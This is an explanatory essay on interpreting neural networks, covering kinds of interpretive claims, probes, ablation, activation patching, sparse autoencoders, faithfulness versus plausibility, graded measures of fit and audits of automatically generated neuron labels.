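# Degrees of Fit in Interpreting Neural Networks, and What It Means to Interpret One

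## What is being interpreted, and what does an interpretation claim?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the numbers that govern those steps, adjusting them little by little until the outputs are good. So although developers design the training, they almost never understand what it has produced inside the network, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out. Interpretability researchers try to explain in human terms what a network's internal activity stands for or computes. In this field, "interpretation" can mean assigning a meaning to a piece of activity, as a translator does with a foreign word, or describing how a mechanism works, as an engineer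 might with a machine that someone else built.

### Units, weights and activations

Consider a network that judges film reviews from two facts only: whether the review contains the word "not" (n is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not) and whether it contains the word "good" (g, likewise). Between these inputs and the output sits one unit. It multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a weight, adds the results to a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative:

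h = max(0, 0.8n + 0.6g − 0.5)

The verdict is v = g − 2h, where h is the unit's activation on the input. A positive v means favourable and a negative v means unfavourable. For a review with "good" alone, h is 0.1 and v is 0.8. For "not good", h rises to 0.9 and v falls to −0.8. With so few numbers, the unit is easy to read. It is most active on "not good", and it reverses the positive effect of "good" on the verdict. This reading is slightly inaccurate, since "not" by itself produces an activation of 0.3.

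Larger networks arrange units in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the one before as its input. The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction in that space gives each unit a weight. If two units have activations 0.9 and 0.3, their weighted sum along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.78. Researchers care about directions because single units are often "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. A feature here is a property of the input that a unit or direction tracks. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues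 (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many papers also call the unit or direction itself a feature, which invites confusion between it and the property it tracks.

For the toy network, the two formulas are a complete description and very nearly an explanation. For a much larger network, a complete description explains far less. The largest version of Meta's language model Llama 2 has 70 billion adjustable numbers, all open to inspection. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, grant that such a model could in principle be written out as one giant mathematical function, but argue that the result would be "useless" as an explanation of what the model does in a particular context. The function would let us calculate the output for any input, but it would not sort billions of operations into parts with identifiable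 jobs or pick out the few that matter to a given behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that had learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). Researchers recognised only in retrospect that it used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves.

### Four kinds of claim

A full-sized version of the review network might have thousands of units, take whole reviews as input, and handle "not good" and "never dull" correctly. A researcher studying it might make any of four claims, each needing stronger evidence than the one before.

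The most modest claim is that a certain unit, say unit 57, responds to negation. This claim describes a pattern in which the unit's activation is high when a review contains a negating word and low otherwise. To support it, the researcher runs many reviews through the network and checks how well the description predicts the activations, which can be measured with several different scores. The claim can be true even if nothing later in the network uses unit 57.

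Saying that the activity of unit 57 represents negation makes a stronger claim, that the activity serves as the network's stand-in for negation. Millière and Buckner give three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories set for representation. The activity must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the network must be able to misrepresent the feature. If unit 57 stood for negation, we would expect, among other things, some mistakes traceable to it. For example, the unit might become active on a review that reads "not only good but superb" and cause the network to return an unfavourable verdict.

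A third researcher might claim that a particular circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components and connections, produces the reversal of verdicts. The circuit might contain unit 57 and forty others, so evidence about unit 57 alone would not be enough. The researcher has to show that the reversal still happens when only the circuit is working and stops when the circuit is disabled, using reviews other than those that suggested the circuit.

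The most ambitious claim is that the network carries out a certain algorithm: find the evaluative word, check whether a negation governs it, and flip the verdict if so. A rival algorithm would get the same results on ordinary reviews by looking up "not good", "not bad" and "never dull" in a stored list of phrases. The same circuit could be doing either. Input and output alone cannot show which, so the researcher must find the internal state that is supposed to mean "negated", change it, and see whether the verdict flips whatever the evaluative word is. The formal theory of such matches between algorithm and network is called causal abstraction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that the function a language model computes is enough to describe what it does, but interpretability requires understanding how it does it.

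These claims are ordered by how much evidence they need. A researcher can make a later claim without having established the earlier ones, for example by locating a circuit without knowing what any unit in it represents. Other authors divide claims differently. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a single feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the kind of evidence behind them, using the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and insist that evidence at one level does not justify claims at the next. Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If its activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the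 layer computes it. If changing those activations changes how often the chatbot refuses, the researcher may say that the change has that effect under the conditions tested. This does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Counterfactual claims are harder still to support, such as a claim about what change would have made the chatbot refuse a particular prompt that it in fact complied with.

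Researchers usually call claims about circuits and algorithms "mechanistic", but they disagree about what the word means. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who used it from 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. They count four uses of the term. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it discovers the causal mechanisms that lead from input to output through the network's internal states. In the broad technical sense, any description of a network's internals qualifies, causal or not. The other two senses are cultural. One covers all work from a community with roots in AI safety, whatever its methods, and the other covers the whole field of interpretability. Some researchers want a stricter standard,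 which requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that most early work would fail it, including the well-known account of induction heads, components that let a language model continue "ABABA" with "B" by looking up what followed "A" earlier. Williams and colleagues prefer the meaning used in philosophy of science, where a mechanistic explanation shows how parts produce a phenomenon through what they do and how they are organised.

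### The basic tools

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations and predicts some property of the original text. To probe the review network for negation, a researcher labels a few thousand reviews as containing a negation or not, records a layer's activations on each, trains the probe on most of these records and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well on the test, the activations carry information about negation in a form it can extract. Even that modest conclusion needs a comparison, because probes also recover a good deal from networks with randomised weights, as Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers*. He describes a safeguard devised by Hewitt and Liang, in which the researcher also trains the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can match only by memorising, and subtracts that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. The difference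 tends to be large for linear probes, which only weigh and add activations, and small for more complex probes, a sign that the complex ones may owe their accuracy to memorising.

Even a wide margin does not show that the network uses the information. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained networks on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the activations. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

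Ablation goes further by interfering with the network. The researcher removes a component's contribution and records how the output changes. In the toy network, setting h to zero moves the verdict on "not good" from −0.8 to 1, so the reversal depended on that unit. The size of the effect varies with the replacement value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to substitute the component's average activation, since zero has no special meaning for a network. If the four possible inputs are equally common, the average of h is 0.325, and substituting it moves the verdict only to 0.35. Ablation disturbs everything a component contributes, so a drop in performance does not show which contribution mattered. A small drop does not prove that the component was unimportant, either, because some language models contain backup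 components that become active when the usual ones fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, is more selective. The researcher runs the network on one input, stores an internal value, and then runs the network on a second input with the stored value replacing the one that would have occurred there. In the toy network, inserting h = 0.9 from "not good" during the run on "good" lowers the verdict from 0.8 to −0.8. Since the two reviews differ only in the word "not", the experiment isolates what the unit contributes to that difference. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the choice of inputs with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" helps locate the components that deal with the landmark,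 whereas inserting activations from an Italian version of the sentence helps locate where the model stores the language of the text.

The direction of the transfer also matters. Taking a value from a run that shows the behaviour and inserting it into one that does not tests whether the value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse tests whether the original value is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give very different results. Suppose component C is active only if A and B both are. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still in the wrong state, but spoiling either one breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of them, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, and spoiling just one has no effect. A researcher who tests only one direction could therefore miss much of the circuit.

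Interchange interventions cannot detect components that respond only to what the two inputs share. Exchanging activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal components that deal with the person, but not those that only register that the answer should be a country. The results hold only for the kinds of input tested, and a stored value may make no sense in its new context. For such reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a single successful patch as weak support for a circuit. It considers the evidence strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and all these results carry over to new examples.

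These techniques require the researcher to have some idea of where to look or what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead generates candidates. It is an auxiliary network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list with only a few nonzero entries, then rebuilds the original activations by adding up one stored direction for each of those entries. The stored directions form a dictionary of candidate features, and a person or a language model can label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

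A good SAE shows that most activations can each be approximated with a few entries from its dictionary. But using these approximations in place of the activations can hurt the model's performance. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers did this in OpenAI's GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million entries, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary also depends on the text used to build it. SAEs built from general text mostly lacked a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs built from chat transcripts had one. Shi and colleagues also cite a control experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. So sensible-looking entries are not by themselves evidence that the network computes with them. And since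 an SAE decomposes activations, it doesn't describe the weights, which do the computing.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An interpretation can be plausible without being faithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but does not reflect how the program reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

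Usefulness does not guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Its users would make better decisions, because they would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They conclude that human ratings of an explanation measure only its plausibility, because raters who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Labels on units and directions can also be plausible without being faithful. Sharkey and colleagues note that one can often find a plausible description of the inputs that score highest on an arbitrary direction in a network's activation space.

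Tests of faithfulness therefore have to compare the interpretation with the network, usually by intervening on the network and checking whether the result matches the interpretation's prediction. In research on circuits, "faithfulness" has a narrower meaning, the share of a behaviour that the circuit preserves when it works alone.

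## Why does an interpretation fit a network to a degree?

In the years before 2020, researchers who tested whether an interpretation method was faithful tended to conclude that it was not. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was partly because researchers treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. In the same paper that separated faithfulness from plausibility, they argued that nearly every method will fail a strict yes-or-no standard, and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, and where.

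### The case against a yes-or-no standard

The field had no agreed definition of faithfulness, so Jacovi and Goldberg examined the tests that researchers were using and identified three underlying assumptions.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it interprets two models differalthough their predictions agree. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed in 2019 how to produce such cases on purpose, by training a model to mimic another's predictions while yielding different explanations. The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Kindermans and colleagues relied on this when they shifted every input by a constant and checked whether the explanation changed while the decision stayed the same. The linearity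 assumption is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Tests of heat maps, which highlight the words that supposedly mattered most, rely on this assumption. The researcher erases those words and expects the decision to change.

Such tests can refute a method with a single bad case, but confirming it could require checking every possible input. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that bad cases will nearly always exist, because an interpretation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. They conclude from the pigeonhole principle (if there are more letters than pigeonholes, some pigeonhole must hold at least two) that the interpretation will deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs.

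This last step doesn't quite follow. The pigeonhole principle shows that a method with too few possible interpretations must give the same one to two inputs that the network processes differently, but that interpretation may be true of both. In the toy review network, the unit's activation h exceeds 0.5 exactly when a review contains both "not" and "good". That statement leaves out the difference between activations of 0.1 and 0.3, but it has no exceptions. Losing information leads to errors only when the shorter account includes claims about what it has simplified.

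Some of the counterexamples also count against the assumptions more than against the methods. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that many different sorting algorithms produce the same result. If two networks reach the same predictions in different ways, a good method should interpret them differently. Jacovi and Goldberg did not defend the three assumptions and left their merits for later discussion. Their case for grading still holds, because most interpretations that people would find useful simplify in ways that introduce errors.

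Jacovi and Goldberg proposed grading the faithfulness of interpretation methods in two ways. One is across models and tasks, since a method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions. The other is across inputs, since a method that fails in general may still be reliable for a neighbourhood of similar inputs, or for a single decision, and people could use it there. They wanted a formal standard for when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful, but left it to the field to formulate one.

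Graded scores are now common. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) defines a faithfulness metric as a function that returns a real number for a given input, output, explanation and model. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) scores a language model's explanations on each question by whether they cite the concepts that affected the answer, then averages the scores over a dataset. Olah expects success at matching a network's mechanisms to be "probably more of a spectrum than binary".

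Researchers still have no agreed measure of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds the operational details of Jacovi and Goldberg's framework under-specified and proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers use different proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions vary across tasks and models. Theories of causal abstraction often start from an exact match, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* objects that this "hard equivalence" makes partial explanations difficult to reason about. How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on what someone wants to do with it.

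### Five ways to fall short

Suppose a researcher describes the toy unit as a detector of "not good" that activates at 0.9 when both words are present and at 0 otherwise. The table compares this description with the network, whose verdict is v = g − 2h.

| Words in the review | Actual h | Described h | Actual verdict | Verdict with described h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" only | 0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
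| "good" only | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

One way to grade the description is by the share of inputs on which it is exact. It is exact on two of the four kinds of review, or 50% of reviews if all four are equally common. If 97% of reviews contained neither word and each of the other three kinds made up 1%, the same description of the same network would be exact on 98% of them. For this reason, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats faithfulness as relative to a distribution of data.

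If all inputs are equally common, the detector description is wrong by 0.1 on average and by 0.3 at worst. Researchers often convert errors into a fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a description that does no better than always guessing the average activation. The detector description scores about 0.79. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a much more elaborate case. In a natural language autoencoder, one network turns an activation into an English description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's versions for three of its Claude models score about 0.6 to 0.8.

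Fit also depends on how much of the network's behaviour the description recovers. If we replace the toy unit's real activations with the described ones, adding "not" to "good" still turns a favourable verdict into an unfavourable one, but "not" alone no longer gets an unfavourable verdict. So the description accounts very well for reversal and less well for the verdicts as a whole.

The share of behaviour that an interpretation explains also depends on the baseline. Vaintrob (2025), in *Dmitry's Koan*, considers a program that predicts the next word by counting which words usually follow the last two or three. Such a program accounts for almost all of a large Llama model's improvement over an untrained network in loss, the penalty for predicting text badly, yet it predicts worse than GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model of 2018. Suppose the untrained network has a loss of 11, the counting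 program 3, the small model 2.8 and the large model 2. The program has then closed 8 of the 9 points between the untrained network and the large model, or 89%. If we measure from the small model instead, its score is −25%.

An interpretation can also leave out components. The toy network has only one unit between input and output, so a description of that unit leaves none out. In the full-sized version, a circuit of forty-one units might reproduce the reversal perfectly and still leave thousands of other units unexplained. Each of Anthropic's autoencoders takes its input from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, so even a perfect score there would not show what the other layers contain.

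Finally, a description can be coarse. "h exceeds 0.5 exactly when both words are present" is true for every input, but it doesn't explain why "not" alone produces an unfavourable verdict. Vaintrob's "koan" is that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, endorse this and add that one must also choose a metric to define precision. They think the right choice depends on the interpreter's aims. Someone who wants to guarantee that a system is safe needs a more precise account than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

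Some of the mismatch comes from the network. Vaintrob lists several sources of imprecision present in any realistic case, including noisy training data, a finite sample of examples and random choices during training. The units may also be unable to compute the ideal function. Units like the one in the toy network can only produce graphs made of straight segments, so a network of them can approximate a smooth wave but never match it everywhere. The interpretation "this network computes a wave" will therefore be slightly wrong, however carefully the researcher worked it out.

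Networks may also use spare capacity to memorise particular examples. Vaintrob imagines a circuit that stores a single quotation from an obscure piece of fan fiction, one that fans have posted online a few dozen times. The circuit improves the model's predictions. But an interpretation that described every such circuit would become a list of special cases, and Vaintrob thinks any useful interpretation must be allowed to leave them out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the related point that a pattern can be real even when noise interrupts it.

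### What a single score hides

Fit varies in so many ways that two very different descriptions can get the same score. Suppose description A of a unit is wrong by 0.1 on every input, while description B is exact on 90% of inputs and wrong by 1 on the rest. Both have a mean error of 0.1. Squaring the errors before averaging penalises large ones more heavily, so A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.1, where lower is better. B is better if we count exact matches (90% to 0%), but A is better if we count matches to within 0.2 (100% to 90%).

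We need more than these averages to choose between A and B. If only errors above 0.5 affect the rest of the network, A's mistakes are harmless but B's are not. But if B's mistakes all occur on sarcastic reviews, a researcher who noticed this could make B exact by adding one clause, or use it only on sincere reviews, as Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal for grading across inputs would allow.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace disagreements between faithfulness scores to three choices made in designing any score: which inputs to compare, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results into one number. They reconstruct eight existing scores in these terms, all for explanations that rank or select parts of the input. They also prove that some widely used scores can rank the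 same two explanations in opposite orders.

Two measures of fit can disagree about which explanation is better. Suppose a classifier gives a review 0.6 points if it contains "superb" or "excellent" (having both adds nothing) and another 0.4 if it contains "funny". It gives 1 point to "superb, excellent and funny". One explanation of that score names "superb" and another names "funny". To measure sufficiency, we keep only the named word and see how far the score falls. It falls by 0.4 with "superb" and by 0.6 with "funny", so "superb" is the better explanation. To measure comprehensiveness, we delete only the named word. Deleting "superb" changes nothing, because "excellent" is still there, while deleting "funny" lowers the score by 0.4, so "funny" is the better explanation by this measure. Both results are correct, because sufficiency measures how much a word contributes by itself and comprehensiveness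 measures how much the score depends on it when the other words are present.

An interpretation can also match a network's outputs while getting its mechanism wrong. Olah studied a small network that computes absolute values, using one unit for the positive values of each input number and another for the negative ones. He then trained a transcoder, an auxiliary network similar to an SAE that reads a layer's input and predicts its output. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a unit that recognised that input and supplied its answer directly, which no unit in the original network did. A researcher who checked only whether the answers were right would miss this difference, and the transcoder could behave differently from the network on unfamiliar inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires matching outputs, from explanatory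 faithfulness, which depends on how closely an explanation's intermediate steps match the network's activations.

### Fit, confidence and vague words

Jacovi and Goldberg ask for criteria that measure both the "extent and likelihood" of faithfulness, which are different quantities. Suppose a proposed algorithm correctly predicts the network's output in 83 out of 100 randomly chosen tests. The usual statistical approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 90% for its true success rate. With 8,300 successes in 10,000 tests, the interval shrinks to between 82% and 84%. The additional tests give the researcher a much more precise estimate of the degree of fit, but they don't improve the fit.

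It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and read a researcher's confidence in an explanation as its degree of fit. If a researcher is 83% confident that the full-sized review network flips its verdict when it finds a negation, rather than looking phrases up in a list, the 83% measures her confidence and not the share of reviews for which the flipping rule works. She may think that the network uses the rule either for every review or for none. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) keeps the two quantities apart. It takes a candidate explanation as given and evaluates the discrepancy between explanation and network under matching interventions. The statistical guarantees it seeks are "anytime-valid", meaning that they still hold if a researcher watches the results come in and stops early. These guarantees concern how well we know the discrepancy, not how small it is, so a very poor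 explanation could still have an excellent guarantee.

Vagueness is also different from imperfect fit. Suppose unit 57 is active on 100 reviews in a sample. Eighty of them contain "not", "no" or "never", fifteen contain "hardly" or "barely", and five contain no such word. Whether the unit responds to negation in 80% or 95% of these cases depends on whether "hardly" and "barely" count as negations, which ordinary English doesn't settle. The researcher can settle it by listing the words that count. Any remaining exceptions are failures of fit, and she can't remove them with further definitions unless she changes the claim.

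The behaviour that researchers want to explain can be vague too. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that we often have only a "vague, partial characterization" of the task a network performs. Jacovi and Goldberg called the requirement that explanations be faithful "vague and incomplete", and Shanklin and colleagues develop that thought. If an explanation only names three words, it could mean that the decision depends on them or that they would be enough to produce it. Until someone specifies which, there is no definite claim to compare with the network. Once a researcher has fixed the claim, the comparisons and how to combine them, the score is definite, but it will usually still be less than perfect.

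### The full trace

For any network and any input, we can write down every arithmetical step between input and output. In the toy network, the trace for "not good" is two lines long: 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.9, and 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this trace the "straightforward explanation" and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. One might therefore object that degrees of fit are unnecessary, because an exact account is always available and we settle for partial fit only because we want something shorter.

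Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the trace is a valid explanation, because it is complete and accurate, follows the causal steps, and could be shown wrong if it contained an error. But they deny that it is a good one, because it treats every input separately, compresses nothing, uses no general principles and predicts nothing new.

The objection is right that nothing in a network prevents an exact description, so Jacovi and Goldberg's remark that an interpretation by definition loses information holds only for interpretations that leave something out. But our wish for a shorter account cannot explain how *much* fit we lose by shortening. Imagine two networks that each sort the same 1,000 sentences into two groups. One sorts them by whether they contain a negation, apart from ten memorised exceptions. The other has memorised a randomly chosen group for every sentence. A rule based on negation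 correctly predicts 990 of the first network's decisions. No rule of similar length is likely to predict much more than half of the second network's. We wanted an equally short account of both, so the difference in fit must come from the networks.

The trace also leaves out what its numbers stand for. It includes h's value, 0.9, but not the claim that 0.9 indicates a negated compliment. Once someone adds that claim, we can ask how well it holds on other reviews, which is again a matter of degree.

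### Is "83% of tests" simply true?

A more philosophical objection is that truth does not come in degrees, so interpretations shouldn't either. The statement "this algorithm agrees with the network on 83% of these tests" is true if the rate is 83% and false otherwise.

The objection is correct, but faithfulness can come in degrees even if truth does not. A person's height comes in degrees, but "she is 1.8 metres tall, to the nearest centimetre" is either true or false. Similarly, an account can fit a network more or less closely, while a statement of how closely it fits can be true without qualification. The objection also encourages researchers to be specific, since a claim about fit is not definite enough to be true or false until they have named the measure, the inputs and any interventions.

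The objection leaves open whether to accept the interpretation itself. Researchers usually go beyond reporting that "the predictions agreed in 83% of tests" and say that the unit detects negation, or that the network uses the flipping rule. The 83% figure doesn't determine whether those statements are about every case or about what usually happens. A single exception makes them false on the first reading. They may be true on the second, but then we need to know how many exceptions they allow and of what kind.

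An interpretation can fit a network closely and still be false. Šekrst and Geld imagine an autoencoder that describes an activation with two claims: it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The claim about the words may be all that the second network needs to rebuild the activation. Replacing the claim about softening bad news with a false one about the model's purpose would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation. In an experiment, Anthropic's researchers deleted individual claims from such descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did the most damage, but deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones, which suggests that a false claim can improve the score if it is related to the text. Both trends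 were noisy, and the researchers tested only claims about the text the model was reading, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

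## How closely does a description fit the activity of a neuron or direction?

Suppose a researcher labels one unit in a language model "negation". To score the label, she needs to know how active the unit is on each input and whether the concept is present in that input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that 19 seemingly very different evaluation methods from earlier work all compare these two sets of values. The methods differ in who or what decides that a concept is present (paid raters, an annotated dataset or another model), in the inputs they use, and in the formula that computes the score. They apply to anything that produces one number per input, including a neuron, a direction or an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

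### Six scores for one label

In this example, a language model reads 10,000 tokens, which are words and word fragments. The unit is active on 200 of them, 400 belong to negations, and 150 are in both groups. The table gives six scores for the "negation" label. Its last two columns show the average result when half the tokens on the list of negations are removed at random, or when 400 random tokens that aren't negations are added.

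| Score | Calculation | Correct list | Half struck off | 400 wrongly added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of active tokens that are negations | 150 ÷ 200 | 75% | 37.5% | 76% |
| Recall: share of negations that activate the unit | 150 ÷ 400 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 19% |
| Intersection over union (IoU): tokens in both groups as a share of tokens in either | 150 ÷ 450 | 33% | 23% | 18% |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 300 ÷ 600 | 50% | 37.5% | 30% |
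| Correlation between the two lists (1 is perfect) | | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy: share of tokens in both groups or in neither | 9,700 ÷ 10,000 | 97% | 97.5% | 93% |

An accuracy of 97% overstates the fit, because 9,550 of the 9,700 agreements are tokens that aren't negations and don't activate the unit. A label for something that never occurs in the text, such as "Sumerian kings", would score 98%. Removing half of the negations from the list even raises the accuracy.

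The two kinds of tampering follow two sanity checks that Oikarinen and colleagues devised for the scores. They reasoned that a reliable score should fall when a correct label is replaced by one that is too narrow or too broad. Of the 18 scores they tested, only five passed both checks: correlation, IoU, F1, cosine similarity (which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages) and AUPRC (which summarises precision and recall over every possible cut-off). Precision and recall each fail one check when used alone, as the table shows. IoU and F1 always rank labels in the same order, because F1 equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU). Passing both checks is a minimum requirement and does not prove that a score is reliable.

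The table gives precision and recall for the unit as a detector of negations. Oikarinen and colleagues instead treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will be active, which swaps the two names.

### From overlap to simulation

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used IoU in *Network Dissection* to label units in image classifiers. They collected many images labelled for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. Each unit in the networks they studied produces a map of its activation across an image. They enlarged this map to the size of the image, counted the unit as active only where its activation was in its top 0.5% across the whole dataset, and computed the IoU between the active area and the pixels of each concept. If the IoU with a concept exceeded 0.04, they called the unit a detector of that concept.

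This cut-off is very low. If the unit's active region and the concept cover equal areas, an IoU of 0.04 means that the overlap covers less than 8% of each. But the 0.5% rule also keeps scores down. Even if a unit's whole active region lies inside a concept that fills 5% of the pixels, its IoU can't exceed 0.1. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so their results support comparisons between networks better than they support any single label. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that even in ResNet, the network that Bau and colleagues rated most interpretable, only a small fraction of units passed 0.04, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit.

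Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. Among units in one network that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the labels in the final convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first convolutional layer, where units tend to respond to colours and textures, they accepted 37%, compared with 82% of labels written by people. In another experiment, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of a layer with 256 random directions that preserved all the information in it. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so individual units in this network matched human concepts much better than random directions did.

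Network Dissection can only find concepts that someone has already annotated. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, avoided this limit by having GPT-4 write the labels. They showed it passages of text along with a neuron's activations and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone, and they scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. OpenAI, which published the work, reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. Over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

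### An audit of the best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 neurons from those with scores of at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6%. For each neuron, they had another language model, GPT-3.5, list 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered those.

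On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the strings that their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the strings that activated the neurons. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when Huang and colleagues paired labels with neurons at random. So the labels were informative but had many exceptions. For example, one neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

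Labels with so many exceptions could score above 0.8 because the score came from only ten passages, the five that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong for half of the strings it covers. But if 1% of passages contain "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages contains it is about 5%, so the label will usually get a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues' checks confirm this weakness, since correlation passes them when computed over all inputs but fails when computed over the strongest examples and a few random ones.

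In the audited sample, labels with higher GPT-4 scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). But every label in the sample had a GPT-4 score of at least 0.8, so a label that scores 0.8 could still be better than one that scores 0.2.

Some of the labels were also vague, which made them hard to test. More than 30% of the labels Bills and colleagues published contain the phrase "related to". Another label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", so it's unclear whether question marks count. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their tests, so vagueness probably doesn't explain most of the errors.

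Even an accurate label of this kind describes only what activates a neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences. Huang and colleagues therefore tested whether the labels could help a researcher find the neurons that a behaviour depends on. They used interchange interventions on tasks that the model performed perfectly. For example, they ran the model on "The year after 2023 is" while giving some of its neurons the activations they had on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carried the year, the model should answer "2001". The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions that produce the predicted result.

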